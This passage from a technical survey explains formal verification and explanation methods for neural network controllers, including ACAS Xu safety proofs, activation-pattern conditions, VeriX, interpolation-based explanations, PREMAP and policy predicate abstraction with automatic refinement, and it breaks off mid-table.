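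The same gap exists in ACAS Xu. Researchers have verified that its networks order a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. But Bak and Tran found that the whole system does not always avoid collisions, even assuming perfect sensors, advisories that take effect immediately, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

In one of Bak and Tran's examples, a slow aircraft using ACAS Xu encounters a fast one. The networks order a turn as soon as the fast aircraft comes within range, about 60,760 feet away, but the slow aircraft can't get clear in time. As with the braking car, the response is sensible but too late. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

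In a more worrying example, the other aircraft approaches from behind while the aircraft using ACAS Xu is already moving out of its path. The networks then output a turn command that takes the aircraft back into that path, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the system.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft that use ACAS Xu at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, it applies to a modified system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The proof holds for an aircraft only if its software does the same rounding.

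## Conditions that force a decision

Someone who depends on a controller to act needs to know which conditions guarantee that it will. For example, an engineer testing a car wants a sufficient condition for hard braking. Such a condition would describe a subset of the inputs that cause hard braking, known as an under-approximation of the behaviour's preimage.

A sufficient condition is easy to find, because any single input that produces the behaviour gives one. For example, if x is exactly 0.5 and v is exactly 0.8, then the small controller's output u exceeds 0.5. It is harder to find a condition that covers a useful range of inputs and is still readable.

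### Fixing which units are on

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, derive sufficient conditions from the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are on. In the small controller, both units are on when x + v and x − v are positive. The output is then (x + v) − (x − v) = 2v, so the three inequalities

x + v > 0, x − v > 0 and v > 0.25

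force u to exceed 0.5. They describe a triangle in the input space. All other inputs with u > 0.5 turn the first unit on and the second off, which makes u equal to x + v. These two on/off patterns describe the preimage exactly, but a larger network has far too many patterns to list. Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for patterns that put conditions on as few units as possible.

The first method starts from one input and records whether each unit is on or off. It then drops these conditions one layer at a time, starting with the last, and uses Reluplex to check whether the remaining conditions still force the decision. When they no longer do, the method restores the conditions on the layer it just dropped and tries to drop them one unit at a time.

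At x = 0 and v = −0.5, for example, the small controller's first unit is off, its second is on, and u is −0.5. The condition on the second unit can be dropped because that unit can only lower u. The condition on the first unit has to stay, since u could otherwise be positive. The remaining condition, x + v ≤ 0, guarantees that u ≤ 0 and covers 80% of the inputs for which u ≤ 0.

Gopinath and colleagues note that in real networks such conditions "often have tiny support", meaning that few inputs satisfy them. Their second method therefore considers only the units in one later layer. It fits a decision tree to recorded inputs to learn which on/off patterns in that layer go with which decision, and a solver then checks the patterns. One pattern in a later layer can cover many separate convex regions of the input space.

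One test used 384,221 recorded inputs to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The most common fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" matched about 109,000 of them. The solver proved a version of this pattern within five minutes, but only after conditions were added until 48 of the layer's 50 units were fixed. The proved version may therefore match fewer inputs.

They also split the pattern into convex input regions and proved 3,600 of them, taking about a minute for each. The regions came from 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per region.

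To make the regions readable, Gopinath and colleagues fitted a box inside each one. One box guarantees "clear of conflict" under these conditions:

| Measurement | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 39,688 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 1.57 to 1.59 radians |
| Heading of the other aircraft | −3.14 radians |
| Own speed | 491 to 1,176 feet per second |
| Other aircraft's speed | 242 to 382 feet per second |

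The heading has to be exactly −3.14, so the box has no volume. Eighteen of the 20 listed boxes likewise fix at least one measurement to a single value, partly because each box was confined to the range of the recorded inputs that follow the pattern. These 18 boxes are of little use as descriptions of when the network gives an advisory.

The patterns were more useful for speeding up proofs. To prove that every input in a region leads to a certain advisory, one can prove that every input there produces a certain pattern, and that this pattern always leads to that advisory. Each step involves only part of the network. With this method, proving that the network gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower took 7 minutes instead of 31. For another property, Reluplex alone timed out after 12 hours. With patterns, one part of the proof took an hour, and the longest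 job in the other part took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Many of these jobs ran in parallel, so the saving in total computation is smaller than the saving in time.

### Patterns for runway images

The technique became a tool called Prophecy. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied it in *Case Study* to networks that estimate from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. An industrial partner supplied a 24-layer network that was too complex for the available solvers, so the researchers could only check its patterns on 2,777 test images. The patterns for correct estimates were very precise on those images. One such pattern requires only five units to be off, and 1,792 of the images used to find the patterns satisfied it.

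The formal proofs used TinyNet, a network for the same task with 128 inputs and 32 hidden units. Each sequence of consecutive images that followed the same pattern defined a box, which ran from the darkest to the brightest value of each pixel. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, then checked whether the estimated distance stays within 10 metres for every image that lies in the box and follows the pattern. It proved this for 33 of the 111 sequences with at least five images.

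When Kadron and colleagues chose sequences at random, without requiring a common pattern, they obtained no proofs. The patterns therefore seem to pick out images that the network processes similarly. But the proved property is weak, since a network that always output "0 metres" would satisfy it. Proving that the estimates are accurate would require the true position for every image in the box, including images that no camera took.

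### The inputs that matter for one decision

Gopinath and colleagues also looked for measurements that do not affect a decision. When the other aircraft is 48,608 feet away and the two angles are −3.14 and −2.83, their network returns "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

A minimal explanation has this form. It lists inputs whose values are enough to force the decision, and it contains no input that could be left out. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute such explanations for images with a simple loop:

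1. Start with every input fixed at its recorded value.
2. Let one input vary by up to ε, together with any inputs freed earlier.
3. Ask a solver whether the decision can now change.
4. If it can't, leave the input free. If it can, fix the input again and add it to the explanation.
5. Continue until every input has had its turn.

In an illustration with nine inputs, the loop frees six and keeps inputs 4, 5 and 8. As long as these three keep their values, no change of up to ε in the other six can alter the decision. For a network that returns a number, such as a distance, the decision counts as unchanged if the number moves by at most a chosen amount. For each input in the explanation, the solver also returns a counterexample showing one way that changing the input could alter the decision.

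The order in which the loop tests the inputs affects the explanation. Suppose the small controller receives x = 0.5 and v = 0.8, and ε is 0.5. If the loop begins with x, it frees x, because u stays above 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. It then has to keep v, because x = 0 and v = 0.3 would give only u = 0.3. The explanation is "v = 0.8". If the loop begins with v, it frees v and keeps x, and the explanation is "x = 0.5". Both explanations are correct and minimal, but a reader who saw only one would conclude that the input it omits doesn't matter.

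Wu and colleagues begin with the inputs that affect the network's confidence least, which usually gives shorter explanations. They compared their method with Anchors and LIME, which explain decisions by sampling, on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each:

| Method | Average pixels in the explanation | Average time | Explanations that held in tests, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 | 175 seconds | All (proved) |
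| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 seconds | All (proved) |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 seconds | 37 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 seconds | Not tested |

The comparison in the last column is uneven. VeriX's proofs allow each free pixel to change by only 5% of its range, while the test for Anchors replaced everything outside the explanation with parts of 1,000 other images.

The explanations can include pixels from empty parts of an image. On images from a camera on an aircraft's wing, they included both the painted centreline and empty tarmac, because a line on that tarmac would have changed the estimated position.

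Choosing ε is difficult. For one image of a zero, every pixel was irrelevant at 1%, so the explanation was empty. With no limit, the explanation can include every input. In the small controller, every minimal explanation of u > 0.5 would then list both x and v, and so only repeat the recorded input, because u can't be positive when either is −1.

The loop needs one solver call per input, and for traffic signs it took an average of 14 minutes per image. A faster but incomplete verifier cut the time for digits to 106 seconds. The explanations were still sound, but they grew to 331 pixels because any pixel the verifier can't prove irrelevant has to stay in. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes methods that test groups of inputs at once, which takes fewer calls if the explanation is short. *Efficiently Computing Compact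 Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations than VeriX in less time.

### Several decisions in a row

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends minimal explanations from a single decision to a run of k steps. The explanation lists inputs at each step whose values together force all k actions, given the rules for how the environment changes state.

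These rules can make an explanation shorter. In one example, fixing a network's third input at 1 is enough to force its action, and that input never changes between steps. Fixing it at the first step is therefore enough to explain two identical actions in a row, while explaining each step separately would list it twice.

They compared four methods:

- **One large query** chains k copies of the network together and treats the run as a single decision. The solver's task can become exponentially harder as k grows.
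- **Separate steps** explains each action independently and joins the lists, ignoring the environment.
- **Step by step** starts with all inputs fixed and frees what it can at the first step, then at the second, and so on. Because the later inputs are still fixed, any change has to show up first in the current action, so each query needs only one copy of the network.
- **Working backwards** looks for sets of inputs that could alter some action if they changed together, tracing each set back through earlier steps. It then finds the shortest list that contains at least one input from every set.

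The main test used agents that move around a grid, with eight inputs per step and 931 runs of up to 14 steps. The first three rows show searches for an explanation that is minimal at least within each step, and the others show searches for the shortest explanation of the whole run.

| Method | Average time | Average number of inputs listed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large query | 304 seconds | 33 | 98% |
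| Separate steps | 1 second | 34 | 99.9% |
| Step by step | 1 second | 18 | 99.7% |
| One large query, shortest | 405 seconds | 14 | 29.8% |
| Step by step, shortest | 1,396 seconds | 7 | 17.9% |
| Working backwards, shortest | 39 seconds | 7 | 99.7% |

Taking the environment into account clearly helps, since the step-by-step method was as fast as explaining the steps separately and listed about half as many inputs. It is unclear why the large query averaged 14 inputs on the runs it finished, because methods that find the shortest explanation should list the same number of inputs on any given run.

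Bassan and colleagues' method needs exact rules for the environment, which are easier to write for a grid than for a car on a wet road. Each explanation also covers only one recorded run. It guarantees that the controller will take the same actions if the listed inputs have the same values again, but not that those actions are safe.

### Conditions that cover a region

A speed sensor will rarely return exactly the same value twice, so a condition like "v = 0.8" almost never applies again. Kolárik and colleagues compare three kinds of explanation for a small network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4:

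| Kind of explanation | Example | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| Intervals | x₁ from 1 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4 | 19% |
| Any formula | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |

All three conditions are correct, but the network makes this decision in 91% of the input space, so even the last condition misses much of that region.

Interval conditions are the easiest to prove. In the small controller, if x and v both lie between 0.6 and 1, then x + v is at least 1.2 and x − v is at most 0.4, so u is at least 0.8. Fanoos already identifies boxes like this during its search. At a size limit of 1/8, they make up 7 of the 18 boxes it keeps for u > 0.5, but Fanoos then mixes them with the undecided boxes. If it reported them separately, users would get a sufficient condition with almost no extra computation.

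*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows the condition to be any formula that forces the decision. The paper's tool, SpEXplAIn, finds such formulas by Craig interpolation, which starts from two statements, A and B, that can't both be true. A gives the values of a recorded input, and B combines a description of the network with the claim that it makes a different decision. A solver proves the contradiction, and the tool extracts from the proof a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the variables they share, which are the network's inputs. This statement is therefore a condition that the recorded input meets and that forces the decision.

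For the small controller, let A be "x = 0.5 and v = 0.8" and let B include u ≤ 0.5. One possible proof considers three cases:

| Units | What B requires | What A provides |
|---|---|---|
| First off | x + v ≤ 0 | x + v = 1.3 |
| First on, second off | x + v ≤ 0.5 | x + v = 1.3 |
| Both on | v ≤ 0.25 | v = 0.8 |

A conservative version of interpolation stays close to what A provides and returns "x + v ≥ 1.3 and v ≥ 0.8". A more permissive version negates B's requirements and returns "x + v > 0.5 and v > 0.25", which is the whole preimage. Real networks need longer proofs and rarely give such a neat result.

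Labbaf and colleagues tested their tool on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 measurements of a patient:

| Kind of explanation | Inputs not fixed to one value | Average number of conditions | Solver calls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8 | 13 | 0.08 seconds |
| Intervals | 79% | 9 | 40 | 0.53 seconds |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51 | 1 | 0.04 seconds |

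Interpolation was the fastest and let every input vary, but its formulas were more than five times as long. In direct comparisons, its regions and the interval boxes usually each contained inputs that the other lacked.

Because interpolation needs only one solver call, its running time rose much more slowly than VeriX's when the images got larger. When layers were added, however, it rose faster than VeriX's. SpEXplAIn uses a general-purpose solver with no special methods for neural networks, and the deepest network in this test had only four hidden layers of 50 units.

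*PREMAP* doesn't start from a recorded input. It tries to cover as much of the whole preimage as possible, using the linear bounds described earlier. Over the small controller's whole input space, these give

u ≥ (x + v) − (x − v + 2)/2 = 0.5x + 1.5v − 1,

so u certainly exceeds 0.5 wherever x + 3v > 3. PREMAP then splits the space, calculates a tighter bound on each part and collects the regions it has proved, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) also illustrates. Ordinary verifiers choose the slopes of the bounds to improve the worst case, while PREMAP chooses them to enlarge the proved volume.

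The method can split either an input's range or a unit's on and off cases, and the choice can greatly affect how much of the preimage it proves. If it halves the velocity range at v = 0, the proved region grows to x + 2v > 1.75, which is 46% of the preimage. If it instead splits on whether the second unit is on or off, the bounds become exact and the two pieces together make up the whole preimage.

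The pieces never overlap, so their volumes can be added to prove statements such as "the network chooses the first parking space in at least 90% of this square's area".

Marzari and colleagues rate PREMAP as only partly ready for policies trained by reinforcement learning, although it is fast on the aircraft networks. PREMAP analyses one decision at a time, like the other methods that produce regions.

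### Tiny regions and unreadable formulas

A condition can be proved correct and still be useless, either because it almost never applies or because nobody can understand it. Coverage varies widely even for the small controller:

| Condition that forces u > 0.5 | Method | Share of the behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 and v = 0.8 | Fixed values | 0% |
| x + v ≥ 1.3 and v ≥ 0.8 | Cautious interpolation | 14% |
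| x and v from 0.6 to 1 | One box | 19% |
| x + 3v > 3 | Linear bounds, no splitting | 20% |
| x + v > 0, x − v > 0 and v > 0.25 | Activation pattern | 33% |
| Seven boxes | Interval bounds with splitting | 52% |
| x + v > 0.5 and v > 0.25 | Generous interpolation | 100% |

When coverage is low, one option is to measure it and keep splitting. PREMAP can stop at any time with a valid result, and further splitting increases the proved volume but also adds pieces. A list of hundreds of flat-sided regions is no easier to read than the network's weights.

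Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that generality and readability often conflict. Removing redundant conditions sometimes improves both, because a formula with fewer conditions joined by "and" covers at least as many inputs. For the heart attack network, exhaustive simplification reduced the average formula from 51 conditions to about 6, but took 8 seconds per patient instead of 0.04. The same procedure timed out on a network with three hidden layers and on one for handwritten digits. For digits, the version of interpolation that produces the most general formulas averaged 67,331 conditions per image, which no reader could use without further processing.

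Another option is to vary only two inputs and fix the rest. Labbaf and colleagues did this to plot how a patient's age and blood pressure together determine the predicted risk. Such a plot is easy to read, but the proof behind it holds only for patients whose other 11 measurements exactly match the fixed values.

Plots that project the full region onto two inputs avoid this restriction but can make the region look larger than it is. A point appears in the projection if at least one combination of the other inputs makes the condition true. In one case the projection filled the entire plot, although the condition didn't cover the whole input space.

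One can also start with a readable condition and use a solver to check whether it forces the decision. For the small controller, "v > 0.5 and right of centre" passes this check and covers more of the behaviour than the seven boxes. The check takes a single query, but someone has to think of the condition first.

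## Predicate abstraction of the controller in its environment

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) analyses the controller together with its environment, because proofs about single decisions don't establish that a whole run is safe. Its method, policy predicate abstraction, groups states by the truth values of a few predicates, as Graf and Saidi did. It then works out which groups the controller can move the system between, and checks whether any path leads from a starting group to an unsafe one.

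### States, actions and safety

The method needs an exact model of the environment. A state assigns each variable a whole number from a fixed range. Each action has one or more rules. A rule has a guard, which is the condition under which it applies, and an update, which gives the new values of the variables. Guards and updates may use only linear expressions, such as x ≥ y or x − 1. If two rules for the same action apply in the same state, either can take effect, so the model can include actions that sometimes fail.

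The controller is a ReLU network with one output per action, and it picks the action with the highest output. If no rule for that action applies in the current state, the run stops.

A safety property consists of a start condition and an unsafe condition. The controller is safe if no run of any length from a state satisfying the start condition reaches a state satisfying the unsafe condition.

Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the method with two variables, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and an action that lowers x by 1 and has the guard x ≥ y. Suppose x is a drone's battery charge, y is the charge it needs to fly home, and the action is "hover". The drone may start in any state with x ≥ y, and any state with x < y is unsafe. The only predicate is "x ≥ y", so there are two abstract states, "true" and "false".

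In general, an action leads from abstract state A to abstract state B if at least one concrete state s meets three conditions:

- s belongs to A and satisfies the guard of one of the action's rules.
- That rule's update takes s to a state in B.
- The network picks the action in s.

Ordinary predicate abstraction leaves out the third condition, so it allows every action that the environment permits. In the drone example, it includes a move from "true" to "false", because hovering at x = y = 1 lowers the charge to 0, which is no longer enough to get home.

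Now let a network control the drone. Its output for "hover" is ReLU(x − y), and its output for "fly home", which ends the run, is always 1.5. It therefore hovers only if x − y exceeds 1.5. The solver has to find values that satisfy all of the following constraints, where x′ is the charge after hovering:

| Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|
| x, y and x′ are whole numbers from 0 to 5 | Ranges of the variables |
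| x ≥ y | The drone is in "true" and the guard holds |
| x′ = x − 1 | Hovering uses one unit of charge |
| x′ < y | The drone ends up in "false" |
| ReLU(x − y) > 1.5 | The network picks "hover" |

The first four constraints have five solutions, in which x and y are equal and between 1 and 5. The last constraint excludes all five, which removes the move. No path then leads from "true" to "false", so this single predicate proves the drone safe from all 21 possible starting states.

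### What a path in the abstraction proves

To see that the abstraction is sound, suppose the controller is unsafe. Then some real run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ begins in a start state and ends in an unsafe one. If we replace each state in the run with the abstract state that contains it, every step is still a valid move, because the real state sᵢ meets all three conditions for the move to the next abstract state. The abstraction therefore contains a path from an abstract state containing a start state to one containing an unsafe state. So if the abstraction has no such path, the controller is safe.

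The converse fails, because each move on an abstract path can rely on a different concrete state. Suppose the drone always starts with x = 5 and y = 2, and the new unsafe condition is that the charge falls below 2 before the drone turns back. The predicates "x ≥ y" and "x ≥ 2" are both true at the start. The abstraction allows a move from there to a state where "x ≥ 2" is false, because a drone with x = 2 and y = 0 would hover and drop to a charge of 1. The drone that starts with x = 5 and y = 2 can never make this move, because its y stays at 2, so it hovers twice and turns back with a charge of 3.

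The abstract path is a spurious counterexample here, but it would be a real one for a drone that starts with x = 3 and y = 0. That drone hovers twice and reaches a charge of 1. Both drones start in the same abstract state. Adding the predicate "y ≥ 2" puts them in different abstract states and proves the first drone safe.

When the search reaches an unsafe abstract state, Vinzent and colleagues let it continue, since it may still prove other starting states safe.

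### Building the graph

The tool explores forward from the abstract states that contain a start state. For each abstract state and action, it must find every abstract state that could come next. With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ candidates, but simple deductions rule out many of them. For example, hovering doesn't change y, so "y ≥ 2" keeps its truth value. And if "x ≥ 3" is true of the next state, "x ≥ 2" must be true too.

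Each remaining candidate needs a query like the one in the table. For a realistic network, the query also includes the "on" and "off" cases of every hidden unit, and the largest networks Vinzent and colleagues tested had 128 hidden units. A general-purpose solver can take very long on one such query, and building the graph requires many.

In the technical report by Vinzent and colleagues, the last part of the query requires the chosen action's output to be strictly higher than every other output. If two actions tie for the highest output, neither meets this requirement, but the controller still picks one of them, so a proof could miss a move. Exact ties are unlikely with trained weights, and requiring the output only to be at least as high as the others would prevent the problem.

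### Avoiding the expensive query

Most of the engineering went into answering these queries without the full formula. The fastest method leaves out the network and checks whether the environment allows the move under at least one controller. If it doesn't, the network is irrelevant. This check never made the tool slower overall.

Other partial tests keep the network but drop the target state. For example, if the network never picks "hover" anywhere in an abstract state, the tool can skip every candidate for hovering at once. These tests tended to save time with many predicates and waste time with few, so Vinzent and colleagues turned them off for their main experiments.

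The next option is to treat the whole-number variables as real numbers so that the tool can use Marabou, which is much faster on networks than a general solver but works with real inputs. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) describes Marabou as sound and complete for such queries. If no real values satisfy the constraints, no whole numbers do either, and the tool can rule out the move. If Marabou finds a solution, it may contain fractions, so the move may still be impossible with whole numbers.

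Suppose a different network hovers only when x is between 1.2 and 1.8. Marabou could report that the drone can hover at x = 1.5 and y = 0, but x must be a whole number. Branch and bound can settle this by splitting the query into one with x ≤ 1 and one with x ≥ 2. Neither has a solution, so the drone never hovers. In general, the tool keeps splitting on fractional values until it finds a whole-number solution or rules out every branch. This always ends because the ranges are finite.

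The other way is to simplify the query and pass it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. While working on the real-valued version, Marabou calculates bounds on the input to each unit. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off, Z3 doesn't have to check both cases. For instance, x − y is never negative in the abstract state "x ≥ y", so the first drone's only unit is always on.

Vinzent and colleagues compared five combinations:

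| Method | Exact? | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 alone | Yes | Finished in only a few cases |
| Marabou, then Z3 | Yes | Much better, but still slow |
| Marabou, then Z3 with some units fixed | Yes | Sometimes much faster again |
| Branch and bound with Marabou | Yes | Fastest exact method |
| Marabou alone | No | Slightly faster still |

Marabou alone can add moves that don't exist, but it never removes a real one, so its safety proofs remain valid. It seems to add few moves in practice. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in an earlier paper with the same title, tested it on a car-racing problem and found almost exactly as many abstract states as with the exact methods. The counts differed visibly only for the smallest network with the smallest set of predicates. They warned that results on one problem may not carry over to others.

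### Results on four planning problems

The 2022 experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each, trained by trial and error on four problems:

- In **Racetrack**, a car accelerates and steers on a grid and must not hit a wall. The model checks only where each move ends, so a car can pass through a wall without counting as unsafe.
- In **Blocksworld**, a gripper rearranges six or eight blocks, and too many blocks on the table is unsafe.
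- In **SlidingTiles**, the controller solves a puzzle with eight tiles, and one particular tile must never be in one particular place.
- In **Transport**, a truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not cross with more than one on board.

Moves in Blocksworld and SlidingTiles can fail, and each failure raises a cost counter for the block or tile. Only some of the networks receive these counters as inputs.

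Vinzent and colleagues compared their method with their own implementations of two alternatives. Explicit enumeration runs the controller from every start state and records every state it reaches. Bounded checking uses a solver to search for an unsafe run of one step, then two steps, and so on. Its formula contains a copy of the network for every step, like the large query that Bassan and colleagues tested, whereas a query in policy predicate abstraction contains only one copy. They limited each run of a method to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

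| Problem | Start states | Policy predicate abstraction | Explicit enumeration | Bounded checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 1,000 | Proved nothing until it had every possible predicate | Finished in under a second | Found a crash after three steps |
| Blocksworld | 202 (six blocks) and 4,139 (eight blocks) | Proved all start states safe | Ran out of memory | Excluded violations within four to six steps |
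| SlidingTiles | 4,900 | Proved 4,839 start states safe | Ran out of memory | Found a two-step violation for one network |
| Transport | Over 11.7 million | No safety proof reported | Ran out of memory | Found a one-step violation for two networks |

Bounded checking can find short violations, but it can't prove a controller safe for runs of any length. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) found that it also slowed down quickly as the networks grew. For the largest networks in SlidingTiles and Transport, it couldn't finish checking a single step within 12 hours. They call their implementation "simple", so a better one might have scaled further.

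The Blocksworld proofs are the strongest result because they cover runs of any length, including every possible sequence of failed moves. However, they needed predicates that distinguished everything except the cost counters. The researchers chose the order in which to add predicates and left the counters until last because these matter least for safety. Much of the saving therefore came from a human judgment about what to ignore.

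The same judgment would also have made explicit enumeration easier. If a network doesn't receive the counters, deleting them from the model doesn't change what the controller does. The puzzle then has at most 362,880 arrangements of eight tiles and a gap, which a computer can enumerate easily. The abstraction has a clearer advantage for networks that use the counters, because the counter values can change the controller's decisions.

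Vinzent and Hoffmann suggested in 2021 that users could also use the abstract graph to explain the controller, and refine it to "zoom in", much as users of Fanoos ask for more detail. Unlike an answer from Fanoos, the graph would show what can happen next. But a graph detailed enough for a proof can be far too large to read. The graph for eight blocks needs a separate abstract state for each of the 4,139 starting arrangements.

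### Why a middling number of predicates is fastest

Building the graph was often fastest with a medium-sized set of predicates and much slower, or impossible, with a smaller or larger set, although one would expect the time to rise steadily with the number of predicates. In Blocksworld, it was fastest with 40% and 56% of the full set, the two sizes at which the predicates distinguished everything except the cost counters. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues called this pattern "highly characteristic".

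With few predicates, each abstract state covers a large part of the network's input space. Many units can then be either on or off, so each query is slow, especially for larger networks. A coarse abstraction also contains many spurious moves, which lead the search into abstract states that the controller never reaches.

Adding predicates makes each query easier but increases the number of queries. Eight variables with one threshold each, such as "x ≥ 3", give 2⁸ = 256 abstract states, while three thresholds each give 4⁸ = 65,536. The medium-sized predicate sets exclude most spurious moves and keep both the queries and the number of abstract states manageable.

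The controller limits this growth because it picks only one action in each state and so visits only some of the states the environment allows. On Racetrack, Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, analysing the environment together with the network was faster than analysing the environment alone once there were enough predicates. Exploring fewer abstract states saved more time than analysing the network took. Vinzent and colleagues note that this depends on the networks being small.

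Adding start states can also require little extra computation. In the 2021 Racetrack study, the graph grew only slightly after the first 100 random start states, because most later ones led to abstract states that the search had already explored.

### Where the method applies

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists several restrictions: the method needs access to the network's weights and a formal model of the environment, and most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks. The environment model is probably the hardest of these to provide, as it is for Bassan and colleagues' method. For the method described here, the model must also consist of whole numbers and linear rules, which suit a sliding puzzle much better than a moving car.

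These restrictions have loosened only a little. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues) extends the method to controllers made of many decision trees. But *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) still tests networks with two hidden layers of at most 64 units, and leaves continuous variables to future work.

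A proof also covers only one start condition. The tool explores only the states the controller can reach from that condition, so a new start condition requires a new run unless the old one contains it. One could build the graph for all states once and reuse it, but this would give up the reduction in explored states that makes the method practical.

The method treats every possible outcome of an action as equally relevant, however unlikely. In the usual Racetrack problem, the road is slippery and any acceleration can fail. Vinzent and colleagues had to remove this feature, because a car whose every action fails will always crash. Evaluating a controller fairly on a slippery road requires taking probabilities into account.

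Finally, a controller can be safe only because it gets stuck. In the 2022 experiments, a run stops if the network picks an action whose guard is false, such as sliding a tile left when the gap is elsewhere. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) instead restricts the controller to actions that are possible in the current state, as is common in planning. One SlidingTiles controller with layers of 32 units was safe under the old rule but unsafe under the new one, presumably because it had been getting stuck before it could reach an unsafe state.

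The new rule makes the queries harder because whether the network picks an action now also depends on which other actions are possible. For one controller with six blocks, proof time rose from 98 seconds to more than six hours, even with new shortcuts. A version without the shortcuts ran out of time or memory on all but the smallest problems. Even under this rule, a safe controller may never reach its goal, since it could move the same tile back and forth forever.

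## Finding the predicates automatically

Policy predicate abstraction depends on a good set of predicates. In the 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand, and medium-sized sets often worked best. A program that starts with no predicates has to work through the difficult small sets first. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues showed that starting with none is feasible by adapting the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues to neural controllers.

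### Two reasons why a path can be spurious

The drone from the earlier example has charge x and needs a charge of y to fly home, where x and y range from 0 to 5. Its network makes it hover if x − y is above 1.5 and fly home otherwise. As before, the drone starts with x = 5 and y = 2, and its charge must not fall below 2.

An abstract path to a charge below 2 can be spurious because it requires a move that the environment lacks. If the only predicate is "x < 2", the abstraction allows the drone to drop below 2 by hovering once, since a drone with x = 2 and y = 0 would. But the real drone starts with x = 5, so hovering once only takes it to 4. In ordinary predicate abstraction, every spurious path arises this way.

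When a network controls the drone, a path can be spurious even though the environment allows every move. At x = 3 and y = 2, the drone has enough charge to hover again, but the network sends it home. The abstraction may still include the hovering move, because the same abstract state can also contain x = 3 and y = 1, where the network does make the drone hover. That state is then a witness for the abstract move. Vinzent and colleagues call this kind of spuriousness policy-induced.

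The most precise repair would be to add the predicate "the network hovers here", but each such predicate would add another copy of the network to the solver's queries. In *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, an earlier version of the study, Vinzent and Hoffmann note that such queries quickly become infeasible. They therefore approximate the network's choice with simple thresholds, such as "y > 1".

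### How the loop works

Each round of the loop has up to five steps:

1. Search the abstraction for a path from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the controller is safe.
2. Ignore the network and ask a solver whether the environment allows the same sequence of moves from a real start state. Check one move at a time.
3. If the sequence fails at some point, add predicates that track the condition that failed, and start a new round.
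4. If the whole sequence is possible, take the concrete run that the solver found and apply the network to each state in it.
5. If the network picks the required action every time, the run is a real violation. Otherwise, add predicates that split the abstract state where the network first picks a different action, and start a new round.

The new predicates come from weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a statement is whatever must be true before an action for the statement to be true afterwards. Calculating it takes only a substitution. Hovering replaces x with x − 1, so "x < 2" is true after hovering exactly when x − 1 < 2 was true before, which simplifies to x < 3. With both predicates, the abstraction shows one step in advance whether the charge will fall below 2.

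For the drone, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Shortest abstract path to x < 2 | Result of the check | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No moves, since one abstract state contains everything | The start state has x = 5 | x < 2 |
| 2 | Hover once | The charge falls only to 4 | x < 3 |
| 3 | Hover twice | The charge falls only to 3 | x < 4 |
| 4 | Hover three times | The charge falls only to 2 | x < 5 |
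| 5 | Hover four times | The charge could fall to 1, but the network flies home at x = 3, y = 2 | y > 1 |
| 6 | None | The drone is safe | |

The last predicate, "y > 1", comes from comparing the state x = 3, y = 2 with the witness x = 3, y = 1. For whole numbers, it is the same as "y ≥ 2", the predicate that completed the proof for this drone when a person chose the predicates.

Step 4 tests only one concrete run. Even if the network departs from that run, it might follow the same sequence of actions from another start state and reach an unsafe state. Ruling this out immediately would require the kind of large query that slows down bounded checking, so Vinzent and colleagues use the faster single-run test and leave the other runs to later rounds.

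### Excluding one state or splitting it from a witness

Suppose the real run reaches x = 2, y = 2, where the network flies home, and the witness for the abstract move is x = 4, y = 1, where it hovers. Vinzent and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the new predicates.

Concretization exclusion separates the reached state from every other state. For each variable, it adds one threshold just below the reached value and one just above it. Here the predicates are x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3, which are all false only in the reached state.

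Witness splitting separates the reached state only from the witness. For each variable on which the two states differ, it adds one threshold at the witness's value. Here the predicates are x < 4 and y > 1, each of which is true of the reached state and false of the witness.

If the abstract state contained all 36 combinations of x and y, the two methods would divide it like this:

| Method | New predicates | Resulting groups | States in groups where the network always makes the same choice |
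|---|---|---|---|
| Concretization exclusion | 4 | 9 | 22 |
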